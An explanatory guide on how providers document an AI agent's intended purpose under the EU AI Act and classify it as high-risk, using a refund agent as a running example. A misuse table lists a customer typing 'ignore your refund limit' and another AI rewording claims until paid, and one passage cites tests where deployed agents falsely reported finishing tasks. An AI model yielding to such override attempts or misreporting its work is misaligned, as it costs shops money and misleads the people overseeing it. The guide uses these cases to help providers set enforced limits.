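# Documenting intended purpose under the EU AI Act, and how the requirement applies to AI agents

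## What the Act regulates, who must document, and from when

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages, the last in August 2028. The heaviest duties fall on the companies that make AI systems. Whether a company has those duties usually depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the maker intends for it, as described in the maker's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. For example, a program that ranks job applicants and one that ranks films may share most of their code. The maker of the applicant-ranking program will need extensive documentation because it sells the program for recruitment, while the maker of the film-ranking program will need almost none.

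The intended purpose of an AI agent is harder to document. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using external tools such as a web browser or a mailbox, with limited human involvement. Its maker may not know which steps it will take, or sometimes even which tasks customers will give it. If the agent is high-risk, the maker must still document its intended purpose before selling it.

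### A product-safety law

The Act takes its method from the EU's rules for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The manufacturer decides what the product is for, works out what could go wrong in that use, tests the product, writes up the results and the instructions, and declares that the product meets the legal requirements. For some products, an outside body must check the work. The manufacturer then puts the CE marking on the product and may sell it across the EU. National market surveillance authorities act mainly after release, when they can demand the documentation or order a product off the market.

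All of this depends on a stated use. A kitchen scale that is off by two grams is fine for flour but dangerous for medicine, so nobody can judge whether it is accurate enough without knowing what people will weigh on it. The same is true of a software error rate. The maker can use the stated use to work out which hazards to look for and which people and data to test with, and an authority can later compare the product with what the maker promised.

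The definitions in Article 3 show how much hangs on this one idea. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, sets them out in full. A system's "performance" is its ability to achieve its intended purpose. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose which may still result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A "substantial modification" can be a change to the purpose that the provider originally assessed. The 2026 amendments added another link. An AI component now has a "safety function" if averting or reducing dangers to people or property is its intended purpose, and recital 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, leaves it to the provider to determine that purpose.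 (A component whose failure endangers people counts as a safety component too, whatever its maker had in mind.)

Makers therefore have considerable influence over their own obligations. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit that influence by taking into account a maker's advertising and examples as well as its terms of service.

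### Systems, models and the people responsible for them

Seven terms recur at every later step.

| Term | Meaning in the Act | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | A machine-based system, designed to work with some degree of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs (predictions, content, recommendations, decisions) that can influence physical or virtual environments | Software that sorts CVs for a recruiter |
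| General-purpose AI model | A model able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks | Google's Gemini models |
| General-purpose AI system | An AI system built on such a model and able to serve many purposes | A chat assistant that drafts letters, explains tax forms and writes code |
| Provider | The person or body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, or puts the system into service, under its own name | The software company that sells the CV sorter under its brand |
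| Deployer | The person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal non-professional activity | The supermarket chain that sorts applications with it |
| Placing on the market | The first supply of a system or model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free | The software company opens subscriptions to customers in the EU |
| Putting into service | The direct supply of a system to a deployer that will be the first to use it, or a provider's first use of its own system, in each case in the EU and for the intended purpose | A bank starts using a credit-scoring tool that its own engineers built |

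The bank in the last row is both provider and deployer. Many companies now build agents in-house by connecting a bought model to their own databases, and such a company can become a provider without selling anything. A retailer that commissions a system from a contractor and sells it under its own brand is also a provider.

The Act covers providers anywhere in the world that place systems on the EU market, as well as providers and deployers outside the EU when someone uses the system's output in the EU. It exempts systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, and development work before release, except testing in real-world conditions. Free and open-source systems are exempt only if they are neither high-risk nor subject to the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules, so a provider that releases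 a hiring agent as open source must still document it.

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. Under recital 97, models are essential components of systems but need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. The technical file that Article 11 requires describes a system and is built around its intended purpose. Providers of general-purpose models have their own documentation duties in a separate chapter.

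### Why agents count as AI systems

The Act does not use the term "AI agent", but agents fall under its definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). An agent that books business trips, for example, is machine-based because it runs on computers. It has a level of autonomy because it chooses and runs its own searches without a person approving each one. Its explicit objective is to book the trip an employee asked for. It infers what to do next from the request and the web pages it reads, and its outputs include decisions, such as which flight to book, that change a virtual environment, the airline's booking system. Under the definition, a system "may" exhibit adaptiveness after deployment but does not have to, so an agent with no memory between trips still qualifies.

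The Commission reaches the same result in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer from its AI Act Service Desk, which helps companies and authorities. According to the answer, there is broad agreement that an agent must be able to take in input from its environment and act on it, for instance by issuing function calls, which are structured requests to other software. An agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model and usually have some form of interface, which makes it an AI system. The Commission says only "typically" because people use the word "agent" for different kinds of artefact. It concludes that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions of system and model cover them. The rules for both therefore apply.

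The Service Desk highlights a few of those rules. The prohibitions on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities may require safeguards in an agent's design. Transparency duties apply to agents that interact with people or generate content, and the requirements for high-risk systems apply to agents classed as high-risk. A model's level of autonomy or tool use can be decisive when the Commission decides whether to designate it as a model with systemic risk, which brings extra risk-management duties.

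This settles whether the Act applies to agents, but it doesn't help a provider describe the purpose of a system whose tasks are set after it is sold. The Commission calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November members of the AI Act Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, discussed agents as one possible subject for future advice.

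### Most AI products need no technical file

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and documentation duties differ widely between them. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices at the top level, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, apps that make non-consensual intimate images. High-risk systems are the second level. The third level, which includes chatbots and deepfake generators, has transparency duties under Article 50, such as informing people that they are dealing with an AI system. All other systems are minimal-risk.

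Only the high-risk group needs the full apparatus. Before release, the provider of a high-risk system must:

- set up a risk management system and govern the quality of its data
- design the system so that it records logs and people can oversee it
- compile the technical file and write instructions for use
- run a quality management system
- complete a conformity assessment, affix the CE marking and, for most uses listed in Annex III, register the system in an EU database

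After release, the provider must also monitor how the system performs in use. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a safety component of a product regulated under the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. It can also be intended for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring. The tests for each come later. The trip-booking agent would ordinarily not be high-risk under either, but an agent that screens job applicants very likely would be.

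The Act's full list of duties does not apply to every high-risk system. For AI in products under Section B of Annex I, which include cars and aircraft, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and sector law must supply the substantive requirements. For products under Section A, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's duties it will limit because the product law already gives equal protection.

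The European Commission's Service Desk pages repeat an estimate, made while the Commission was preparing the Act, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The true figure is probably lower, because the estimate predates ChatGPT and a large share of today's products are chat assistants or content generators with transparency duties. "No requirements" is also slightly too strong, since Article 4, even in its softened 2026 form, requires all providers and deployers to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI. Still, the estimate is evidence that most AI products do not need a technical file.

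### Dates of application

Under the original Act, the high-risk duties would have started in August 2026 for Annex III uses and in August 2027 for Annex I products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates because, according to its second recital, late technical standards and late preparations in the member states had made compliance more burdensome than the legislators expected.

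| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems on sale before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
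| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products |

The amending regulation records Parliament's position on 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision on 29 June. It is dated 8 July and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the timetable that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the date of adoption, which must be wrong because it precedes both the position and the decision.

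### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before a cut-off date is subject to the Act's high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026, and the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 still use that date. An unofficial copy of *Article 111* from the same month instead sets the cut-off at the date when Chapter III, the high-risk chapter, starts to apply. Under that wording, the postponement also moves the cut-off to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

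A company that releases a CV-screening agent in June 2027 and never changes it would need no technical file for it under the later cut-off, but would need one from December 2027 under the earlier cut-off. The copy predates the signature of the amending regulation, so a provider should check the cut-off in the Official Journal before relying on the rule.

A provider that starts advertising an old office agent for a new high-risk use could also lose the exemption, even if it doesn't change the code. Article 111(2) refers to changes in design, but the recital on the European Commission's *Recital 177* page refers to "design or intended purpose" and equates a significant change with a substantial modification. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the systems have changed. The prohibitions apply to every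 system regardless of its age.

### The draft classification guidelines

The European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 6, published on 19 May 2026, give the fullest official interpretation of "intended purpose" so far. Article 6(5) requires the Commission to issue such guidelines, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, and it had planned to publish them in February. The draft has three parts, which cover general principles, the Annex I products and the Annex III uses. It deals only with classification, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements and on how responsibility moves along the supply chain.

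The guidelines are not binding and will not become binding once adopted. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, argues that market surveillance authorities will still start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that classifies its system differently needs to document its reasons. That seems right, since the Commission wrote the guidelines partly for those authorities.

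As of early December 2026, the guidelines still appear to be a draft. The consultation closed on 23 July, and in September the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still described formal adoption as a future step. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), a report on the 18 November meeting of member-state representatives, does not list the guidelines as a topic. According to Secure Privacy, the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. A provider that classifies an agent now should record that it used the May draft and recheck its reasoning when the final text appears.

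## Writing the statement of intended purpose

Before classifying its system, a provider has to write down what the system is for. The definition of intended purpose in Article 3(12), on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also includes "the specific context and conditions of use". The provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation all count towards the intended purpose, so a sensible provider drafts one statement first and makes them all agree with it.

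### Whose intention counts

Only the provider's intention counts, because Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends. This answers a criticism in White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), a law firm's guide for businesses, that the definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse relies on an intended purpose without saying whether it means the provider's intention, the deployer's or a third party's.

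The firm also asks whether the provider must state its intention in advance or whether others can infer it. This is harder to answer, but the definition favours a stated intention because it refers to the use "as specified in the information supplied by the provider". On that reading, a provider that hopes recruiters will buy its office agent but never says so has not made recruitment an intended purpose. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, however, a high-risk use would count as intended, even if unstated, when the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude that use.

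A user cannot change the purpose that the original provider set. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant, but someone at a customer company uses it to screen CVs anyway. Microsoft's stated purpose stays the same, but the customer may have changed the purpose for itself and taken on a provider's duties.

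An agent also works towards an objective in each run. Under Recital 12 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. For example, a support agent's objective might be to close each ticket in as few messages as possible, while its provider intends it to give customers the refunds they are owed. A provider that copies the agent's standing instructions into the technical file documents the objective but may leave out the purpose.

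### Context, conditions and sales material

The Act defines neither "context" nor "conditions of use". In ordinary usage, the context is who uses the system, in what setting and on whom. The conditions are what must hold for the use to be safe, such as the language of the input or the presence of a trained supervisor. Either can matter more than the task. An agent that summarises messages well enough for a shop's complaints desk may be dangerous at a hospital, where a summary that omits a symptom could delay treatment.

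Human supervision is a condition of use, but it rarely changes a system's classification. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement cannot change a system's purpose or area, so an agent that ranks CVs is still a recruitment system even if a manager approves every ranking. The degree of involvement matters only when a provider argues that its system performs one of the minor tasks the Act exempts.

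Sales material counts toward an agent's intended purpose, presumably because buyers act on it. A deployer may decide how to use an agent after watching a demonstration, without ever seeing the technical file. If only the file counted, a provider could advertise more ambitious uses to customers than it described to the authorities.

The scope of the word "statements" is slightly uncertain. Article 3(12) refers to "promotional or sales materials and statements", which could mean only statements made to sell the product. The Commission's draft guidelines put a comma after "materials", which makes "statements" a separate category that could include a conference talk or an answer from the support desk. A cautious provider will treat anything its staff tell customers about the agent's uses as part of the intended purpose. A company that builds an agent for its own employees should apply the same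 caution to its intranet announcements and training slides.

### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

Foreseeable use outside the intended purpose counts as misuse under Article 3(13), even if nobody acts in bad faith. It can result from interaction with other AI systems as well as from human behaviour. The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of such misuse, but does not have to make the system perform well when it is misused.

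The difference is easiest to see with an agent that a software company sells to online shops for handling refund requests.

| Event | Likely category |
|---|---|
| A customer asks for a refund on a kettle that arrived broken | Intended use |
| A customer types "ignore your refund limit" into the chat | Foreseeable misuse, through human behaviour |
| A customer's own shopping agent files 200 claims overnight and rewords each one until the refund agent pays | Foreseeable misuse, through interaction with another AI system |
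| The shop's fraud-scoring system reads the agent's notes and blocks customers who complain often | Foreseeable misuse, through interaction with another AI system |
| An engineer connects the agent to a hospital's drug dispenser | Probably neither |

The two cases involving other AI systems matter more for agents than for older software, and a provider that considers only what people might type will miss both. An agent accepts requests in ordinary language, so another program can send it thousands of them even if nobody planned the connection. The agent's output is also in ordinary language, which other systems can read and act on.

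### What the Commission asks of the description

Paragraphs 10 and 11 of the European Commission's draft guidelines explain what a description of the purpose should achieve. According to paragraph 10, the intended purpose matters both for classifying a system and for assessing whether a high-risk system meets the requirements. A provider that words its statement to keep its system out of the high-risk category is therefore also choosing the standard for its tests.

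In paragraph 11, the Commission says it wants providers to describe the envisaged use clearly in all the materials that Article 3(12) lists. The description should include the system's functionalities and leave "no ambiguity regarding its scope and its intended use". A provider that intends the system for several contexts or applications should describe them, so that a reader can tell whether any of them makes the system high-risk.

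A provider can check the statement for ambiguity by giving it to two people who did not work on the product, along with ten borderline requests, and asking each of them to sort the requests into intended and not intended. If their answers differ, the wording needs to be clearer.

The requirement to include functionalities is the hardest one to meet for agents. A language model without tools can only produce text, but the same model can move money if a developer connects it to a payment service. Most of what an agent can do therefore depends on its tools, which a description of the model will not cover.

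### Listing what the agent can do

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) proposes an inventory that suits this problem. The paper argues that the provider's basic task is to list every external action the agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people whose rights it can affect. The paper was written in April, before the amending regulation was final, but the inventory does not depend on the dates that regulation changed.

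Their main aim was to find out which other EU laws apply. For each tool, the provider asks four questions:

- Does it process personal data? If so, the General Data Protection Regulation applies.
- Does it work with a connected product, such as a smart meter? That points to the Data Act.
- Does it publish or moderate content on a platform? That points to the Digital Services Act.
- Does it operate in a regulated sector, such as medicine or finance? That sector's own law then applies as well.

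The same list supplies the material for the statement of purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* places classification at Step 2 of its compliance sequence and the inventory at Step 9. Smith's short summary, which has the same title, reverses the order: "Inventory first, classify second." The summary's order is better for drafting, because a provider cannot describe functions it has not yet listed.

The middle column below draws on the paper's entry for a customer-service agent that processes refunds. The last column adds examples of what a provider could overlook.

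| Part of the inventory | Refund agent | Easily overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| External actions | Answers customers, issues refunds, modifies orders, creates tickets, schedules callbacks | Actions that a tool permits but nobody planned, such as changing a delivery address |
| Data flows | Customer messages, order history, payment details | Health details in a customer's explanation; anything the agent stores between chats |
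| Connected systems | Customer database, payment service, ticketing system, email or chat, knowledge base | Systems that read the agent's notes afterwards |
| Affected persons | The customer | The recipient of a gift, a cardholder who is not the customer, staff who take over difficult cases |

The inventory usually shows that an agent can do more than its provider intends. The provider can extend the statement to cover the extra action or remove the tool, which is usually safer. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises email. It needs to read the inbox, so the provider should connect it to the read function and leave out sending and deleting.

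Some agents find and connect to new tools while they are running, so their tool inventory is never complete. According to the paper, the list the provider assessed may already be out of date. A provider that wants its statement to remain true should settle on a fixed list of tools before release. If it sells several agents that work together, such as one that reads claims and one that pays them, it should describe the combined system as well as each agent. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system for classification when together they serve a high-risk purpose.

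### Permissions, limits on autonomy and stopping conditions

Article 3(12) does not mention permissions, autonomy or stopping conditions. The following points are drafting suggestions, not legal text, but they all fit under "conditions of use".

**Permissions.** The statement should cover what the agent may read, what it may change and what enforces these limits. Nannini and colleagues argue that an instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. The software around the model has to enforce the restriction. "The payment service rejects refunds above €100" is therefore better than "we instruct the agent not to exceed €100", if it is true.

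**Limits on autonomy.** The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe a range from systems that people operate entirely by hand to systems that run without human involvement. "Semi-autonomous" could mean almost anything in that range, so a provider should set the limit for each action. This automation boundary, as Nannini and colleagues call it, sets out which actions need a person's confirmation, which do not, and when the agent must escalate. They consider it too coarse to require approval for all financial actions, since that treats a small routine payment like a large suspicious one. They also expect deployers to be able to adjust the boundary, so the provider has to state how far deployers may move it.

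**Stopping conditions** determine when the agent must end a run or hand over to a person, such as after repeated errors or a set number of steps. The provider should also define when a task counts as finished. Nannini and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which deployed agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system contradicted them. A refund, for example, should therefore count as paid only when the payment service confirms it.

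### A poor statement and a good one

A poor statement for the refund agent could read:

> Our AI agent resolves customer issues from start to finish. It connects to your existing tools and takes the right action every time, with human oversight where appropriate. It is not intended for high-risk uses.

A better one is longer and much less exciting:

> The agent handles refund requests from consumers who bought goods in the deployer's own online shop. It works by web chat, in English and German, for shops in Ireland, Germany and Austria. The agent reads the order record and the shop's refund policy. It then pays the refund to the original payment method or passes the request to staff, and writes a note on the support ticket. It has no other tools and cannot change orders, addresses or payment details. It pays refunds of up to €100 without approval, with a maximum of €200 per customer in 30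 days. The payment service blocks refunds above these limits until staff approve them. Only staff may refuse a refund. The shop may lower the limits but not raise them. The agent hands over to staff if the customer asks for a person, if the records conflict, if the payment service reports an error, or after 15 steps. The shop must have trained staff available whenever the agent is running. The agent is not for assessing creditworthiness, pricing insurance or evaluating staff.

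In the poor version, "customer issues" has no boundary, so at a bank it would include a rejected loan. "Your existing tools" makes the agent's functions depend on which tools the customer connects, and "where appropriate" doesn't assign anyone to oversee the agent. Nannini and colleagues consider a generic exclusion like the poor version's last sentence insufficient if the agent's design makes high-risk uses easy for deployers.

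A tester can check almost every line of the good version. She can ask for €101, write in Spanish or give the agent two conflicting order records, and she knows what should happen in each case. The rule on refusals is there because a wrong payment costs the shop money, but a wrong refusal harms the customer, who may not know how to challenge it.

The refund agent would not ordinarily be high-risk, so its provider would not have to prepare a technical file. In the paper's list, customer-service agents mainly trigger transparency and data-protection duties, but they become high-risk if a deployer integrates them into credit or insurance decisions covered by Annex III. A clear statement of intended purpose still helps the provider show why the agent is not high-risk.

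### How broad the statement should be

A narrow statement needs less testing at first, but it postpones some of the work because it soon goes out of date. Suppose a shop using the refund agent expands to France, or wants the agent to arrange exchanges too. The statement doesn't cover the new use. The shop may go ahead anyway, and once the provider can foresee this, it has to consider the new use as misuse, even though it never offered the feature. If the provider adds the feature itself, a high-risk system may need a new assessment.

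A broad statement goes out of date more slowly, but the provider has to test everything it covers. Nannini and colleagues give a formula for how quickly this testing grows, in which an agent with *k* tools that takes *n* steps can follow up to *kⁿ* different paths. If the refund agent has five tools (order lookup, policy lookup, payment, ticket notes and handover) and takes five steps, there are up to 5⁵ = 3,125 paths. With ten tools there are up to 10⁵ = 100,000, so doubling the tools multiplies the paths by 32. Many of those paths are pointless, and testers can group similar ones, but the formula leaves out differences in language, customers and shop policies, each of which adds more cases.

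A broad statement of intended purpose can also add legal obligations. A phrase such as "supports all HR tasks" covers recruitment, so it could make an agent high-risk because of a feature that few customers wanted.

A reasonable provider will describe the widest use it can test before release, including extensions it already expects to sell, and leave out the rest. Stating a tested maximum also helps. If the provider had tested refunds of up to €250, it could state that limit and ship the agent with a default of €100. Shops could then raise their own limits to as much as €250 without leaving the stated purpose.

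### Common failures

The most common failure is probably marketing that contradicts the technical file. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, observes that many general-purpose AI providers advertise uses in recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which touch on Annex III. It warns that, under the draft guidelines, these providers may not avoid high-risk classification by adding an exclusion to their terms of service. The contradiction can be accidental, because marketing teams rewrite web pages far more often than engineers reopen a technical file. Someone therefore has to compare the two whenever either changes.

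An outsider can detect most of the other failures by comparing the statement with the product.

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Marketing contradicts the file | The file limits the agent to refunds, while the website or a sales demonstration promises help with "any customer problem" |
| The statement describes technology instead of a use | It mentions a language model and an "agentic platform" but no task, user or setting |
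| A tool is missing from the statement | The agent's live credentials let it change addresses or delete records, and the statement mentions neither |
| A limit exists only in the model's instructions | A tester sends a €500 refund with the agent's credentials, and the payment service accepts it |
| Human approval exists only on paper | The product ships with automatic approval switched on, or logs show staff approving hundreds of cases within seconds |
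| The provider ignores a known use | Customer case studies or support tickets describe a use that the statement neither includes nor treats as misuse |
| The provider wrote the statement too late | The first version is dated after the test reports or after the release |

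## Deciding whether the stated purpose makes an agent high-risk

Once the statement of intended purpose is ready, the provider compares it with Article 6, which defines high-risk systems. It has to do this before release. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, it makes no difference whether anyone is using the system yet, because classification depends on the use the provider intends. For an agent with a defined job, the provider can work through the article in this order:

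1. Check whether the agent is a safety component of a product under the laws in Annex I, or is such a product itself. If so, and if the product's own law requires an outside body to assess it, the agent is high-risk under Article 6(1). No exceptions are available.
2. Check whether the purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. If it doesn't, the agent is not high-risk.
3. If it does, check whether the agent profiles people. If so, it is high-risk.
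4. If it doesn't profile anyone, check whether one of the four exceptions in Article 6(3) applies. If none does, the agent is high-risk. If one does, the provider must record its reasons and register the agent.

The check ends at step 2 for the refund agent, which is not high-risk because it isn't part of a regulated product and Annex III does not mention refunds. An agent sold to do any task is harder to classify, since it has no defined job to compare with Annex III.

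### Agents in regulated products

The laws in Annex I cover products such as toys, lifts, gas appliances and medical devices. An agent can fall under Article 6(1) whether it is built into the product at the factory or supplied as an update, an add-on or a remote service.

Some agents are regulated products in their own right. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a clinical agent that suggests diagnoses, which is a regulated product if its intended purpose meets the definition of a medical device. In their table, they classify the whole healthcare category as high-risk "by definition". This is too broad, because the category includes scheduling, and an agent that only books appointments does not diagnose or treat anyone.

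Other agents are components of a product. A component is a safety component if it has a safety function or if its failure can endanger people or property. The 2026 amendment narrowed the first test by tying the safety function to the intended purpose. The original Act did not define "safety function", and the European Parliament and Council were concerned that this could make too many systems high-risk. Article 6(1a) adds that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as convenience, automation or performance is not a safety component.

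Under Article 6(1b), AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component regardless of its purpose, so a provider cannot avoid Article 6(1) by describing its agent as a convenience feature. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. AI that only adjusts heating schedules is not a safety component if the worst result of a failure is a cold room or a higher bill.

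The danger from a fault must be more than theoretical, and purely financial loss does not count. But the European Commission includes wrong outputs, late responses and gradual drift among the possible failures, and all of these can happen in an agent. The Commission expects the system's architecture and an analysis of its failure modes to show whether a fault would be dangerous. It expects the instructions and sales material to show whether the agent has a safety function, so better drafting can change the answer only to that second question.

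Suppose a lift manufacturer supplies its lifts with an agent that reads their sensors and books technicians. The agent has a safety function if the manufacturer intends it to find worn brakes before they fail, but not if it is intended only to shorten technicians' journeys. Even then, it would be a safety component if a lift with bad brakes could stay in service because the agent misread a sensor.

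### When the product needs an outside assessment

A safety component is high-risk only if the law covering the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. Some of these laws let manufacturers assess a product themselves if they follow harmonised standards, which are European standards that give a presumption of conformity. The European Commission considers the AI high-risk even if the manufacturer chooses this option, because the law still subjects the product to extra scrutiny. According to Recital 20 of the amending regulation, a high-risk component does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to give up this option and use an outside body.

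The European Parliament and Council also added an exception for products that need an outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. A voice assistant in a connected speaker would not be high-risk under Article 6(1) if the speaker needed that assessment only because of interference.

The amendment also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. An agent that stops a factory robot when a person comes too close can still be high-risk, but most of its detailed requirements will come from the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add those requirements to that regulation so that they apply by 2 August 2028. The draft guidelines predate this change, so they are not a reliable source for a machinery provider's duties.

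### The uses listed in Annex III

Most office agents are not part of a regulated product, so their classification depends on Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas.

| Area | Listed uses, in brief |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely, categorising them by sensitive traits, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
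| Education and training | Deciding admissions, evaluating learning, choosing a level of education, detecting prohibited behaviour by students |
| Employment | Recruiting people and managing them at work |
| Essential services | Deciding on public benefits, scoring personal credit, pricing life and health insurance, prioritising emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the reliability of evidence, the risk of offending or the risk of becoming a victim; polygraphs; profiling in criminal cases |
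| Migration, asylum and borders | Assessing the risk people pose, examining visa and asylum applications, identifying people; polygraphs |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges or dispute-resolution bodies, influencing elections |

The list of uses is exhaustive. An agent that orders textbooks for a school works in education, but ordering textbooks is not a listed use, so the agent isn't high-risk. The European Commission also stresses that a listed use is not necessarily lawful, so an agent can be correctly classified as high-risk and still be illegal under other laws.

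Who the agent works for can matter too. Several uses cover public authorities and anyone acting on their behalf. In one of the European Commission's examples, an accounting firm uses AI to detect money laundering, which the law requires the firm to look for. The firm acts on its own behalf, so its system does not fall under law enforcement. The result could be different if the police had delegated the work to the firm.

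### Similar agents with different classifications

Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories, from customer service to personal assistants. Most of the agents share one design, a language model that calls tools. According to the paper, the legal differences between them depend on the domain they work in, the external actions they take and the people whose rights they affect. The table below adapts five of the categories and adds some examples.

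| Category | Ordinarily not high-risk | High-risk, unless an exception applies |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Checks invoices against purchase orders and triggers payment | Assesses a consumer's creditworthiness |
| Office and HR | Summarises meeting notes | Screens CVs and ranks candidates |
| IT operations | Restarts servers for an online shop | Acts as a safety component in an electricity network |
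| Healthcare | Books appointments | Suggests diagnoses, as a medical device that needs an outside assessment |
| Research | Summarises patents | Assesses an individual asylum application for the authorities |

Two finance agents can be technically similar even when only one is high-risk. An invoice agent extracts figures from PDFs, compares them with company records and triggers a payment. A credit agent could use the same model and PDF reader to extract figures from a consumer's bank statements and estimate whether she can repay a loan. The credit agent is high-risk because its purpose is to evaluate a person's creditworthiness.

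Credit agents that assess only companies are outside the high-risk list, because the listed use concerns natural persons. Under the European Commission's draft, this applies even when the agent checks an owner who is backing a company loan.

The draft is less clear about sole traders. It says they are natural persons even in their commercial activity. But in the example that follows, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. These statements are hard to reconcile because a sole trader is personally liable for the business's debts. Until the final guidelines resolve this, a cautious provider will either treat an agent that scores sole traders as high-risk or limit it to incorporated companies.

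Nannini and colleagues mark IT agents as high-risk if they work on critical infrastructure, but Annex III covers only safety components of that infrastructure. Article 6(1a) applies throughout the Act, so an agent that merely makes a water company's billing servers run faster should not qualify. Recital 55 also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, but only in critical infrastructure.

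Nannini and colleagues suggest that providers ask what deployers will use the agent for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable. This is good advice for risk assessment, but the classification test is narrower. Under the European Commission's draft, "intended to be used" in Annex III means the same as the intended purpose. If a customer misuses a provider's invoice agent to judge borrowers, the agent's intended purpose stays the same for the provider.

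### Why human review does not change the classification

An agent that only makes suggestions and leaves the decision to a person can still be high-risk. Providers often cite this arrangement as a reason for a lower classification, but the European Commission rejects it because human review doesn't change the agent's purpose and Article 14 requires human oversight of every high-risk system anyway. If oversight were enough to exempt a system, a provider could avoid the other high-risk requirements by meeting that one.

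The agent's recommendation also influences the decision in practice, even if the loan officer is free to disagree. An officer who sees "refuse" next to an application assesses it differently from one who sees only the documents.

Human involvement can still be evidence that one of the exceptions in Article 6(3) applies. For example, it may show that the agent only gathers material for an assessment that a person then carries out from the beginning. But the provider has to show that the agent's task is minor. According to the European Commission, a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

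### The four exceptions

Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose purpose is listed in Annex III. Its four exceptions are meant for systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A provider needs only one of them, and there is no separate test of how risky the system is. The European Commission wants the exceptions interpreted narrowly because the high-risk rules protect fundamental rights. Most of the examples below come from its draft.

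| Exception | What the system may do | What would rule the exception out |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sort school applications by the grade applied for; convert visa documents to text and mark exact duplicates | Ranking files, labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful", suggesting next steps |
| Improving a completed human activity | Flag contradictions in a finished decision; convert it to an accessible format | Proposing a substantially different result |
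| Detecting decision patterns | Compare completed benefit decisions with earlier ones and report differences | Proposing outcomes in live cases; replacing a decision without proper human review |
| Preparatory task | Give a benefits officer the relevant laws and internal guidelines | Evaluating the case or recommending a result |

The third exception gives the system the largest role, since its findings may lead a person to change a decision. The European Commission therefore expects a meaningful review, in which the reviewer should consider the evidence behind the original decision as well as the system's output. This means the system has to explain the discrepancy it found instead of only flagging it.

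An agent can easily stop qualifying for an exception because it chooses its own next steps. Suppose a visa office uses an agent to sort documents into fixed folders. The agent could also detect an incomplete form and start returning it to the applicant, which the European Commission accepts as a procedural task. If the agent then moves applications with unusual travel histories to the bottom of the queue, it is ranking them, and the exception no longer applies. A provider that wants to rely on an exception should remove the tools for ranking, scoring and recommending, and check the logs to confirm that the agent isn't doing these things in its written notes instead.

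### Why profiling rules out the exceptions

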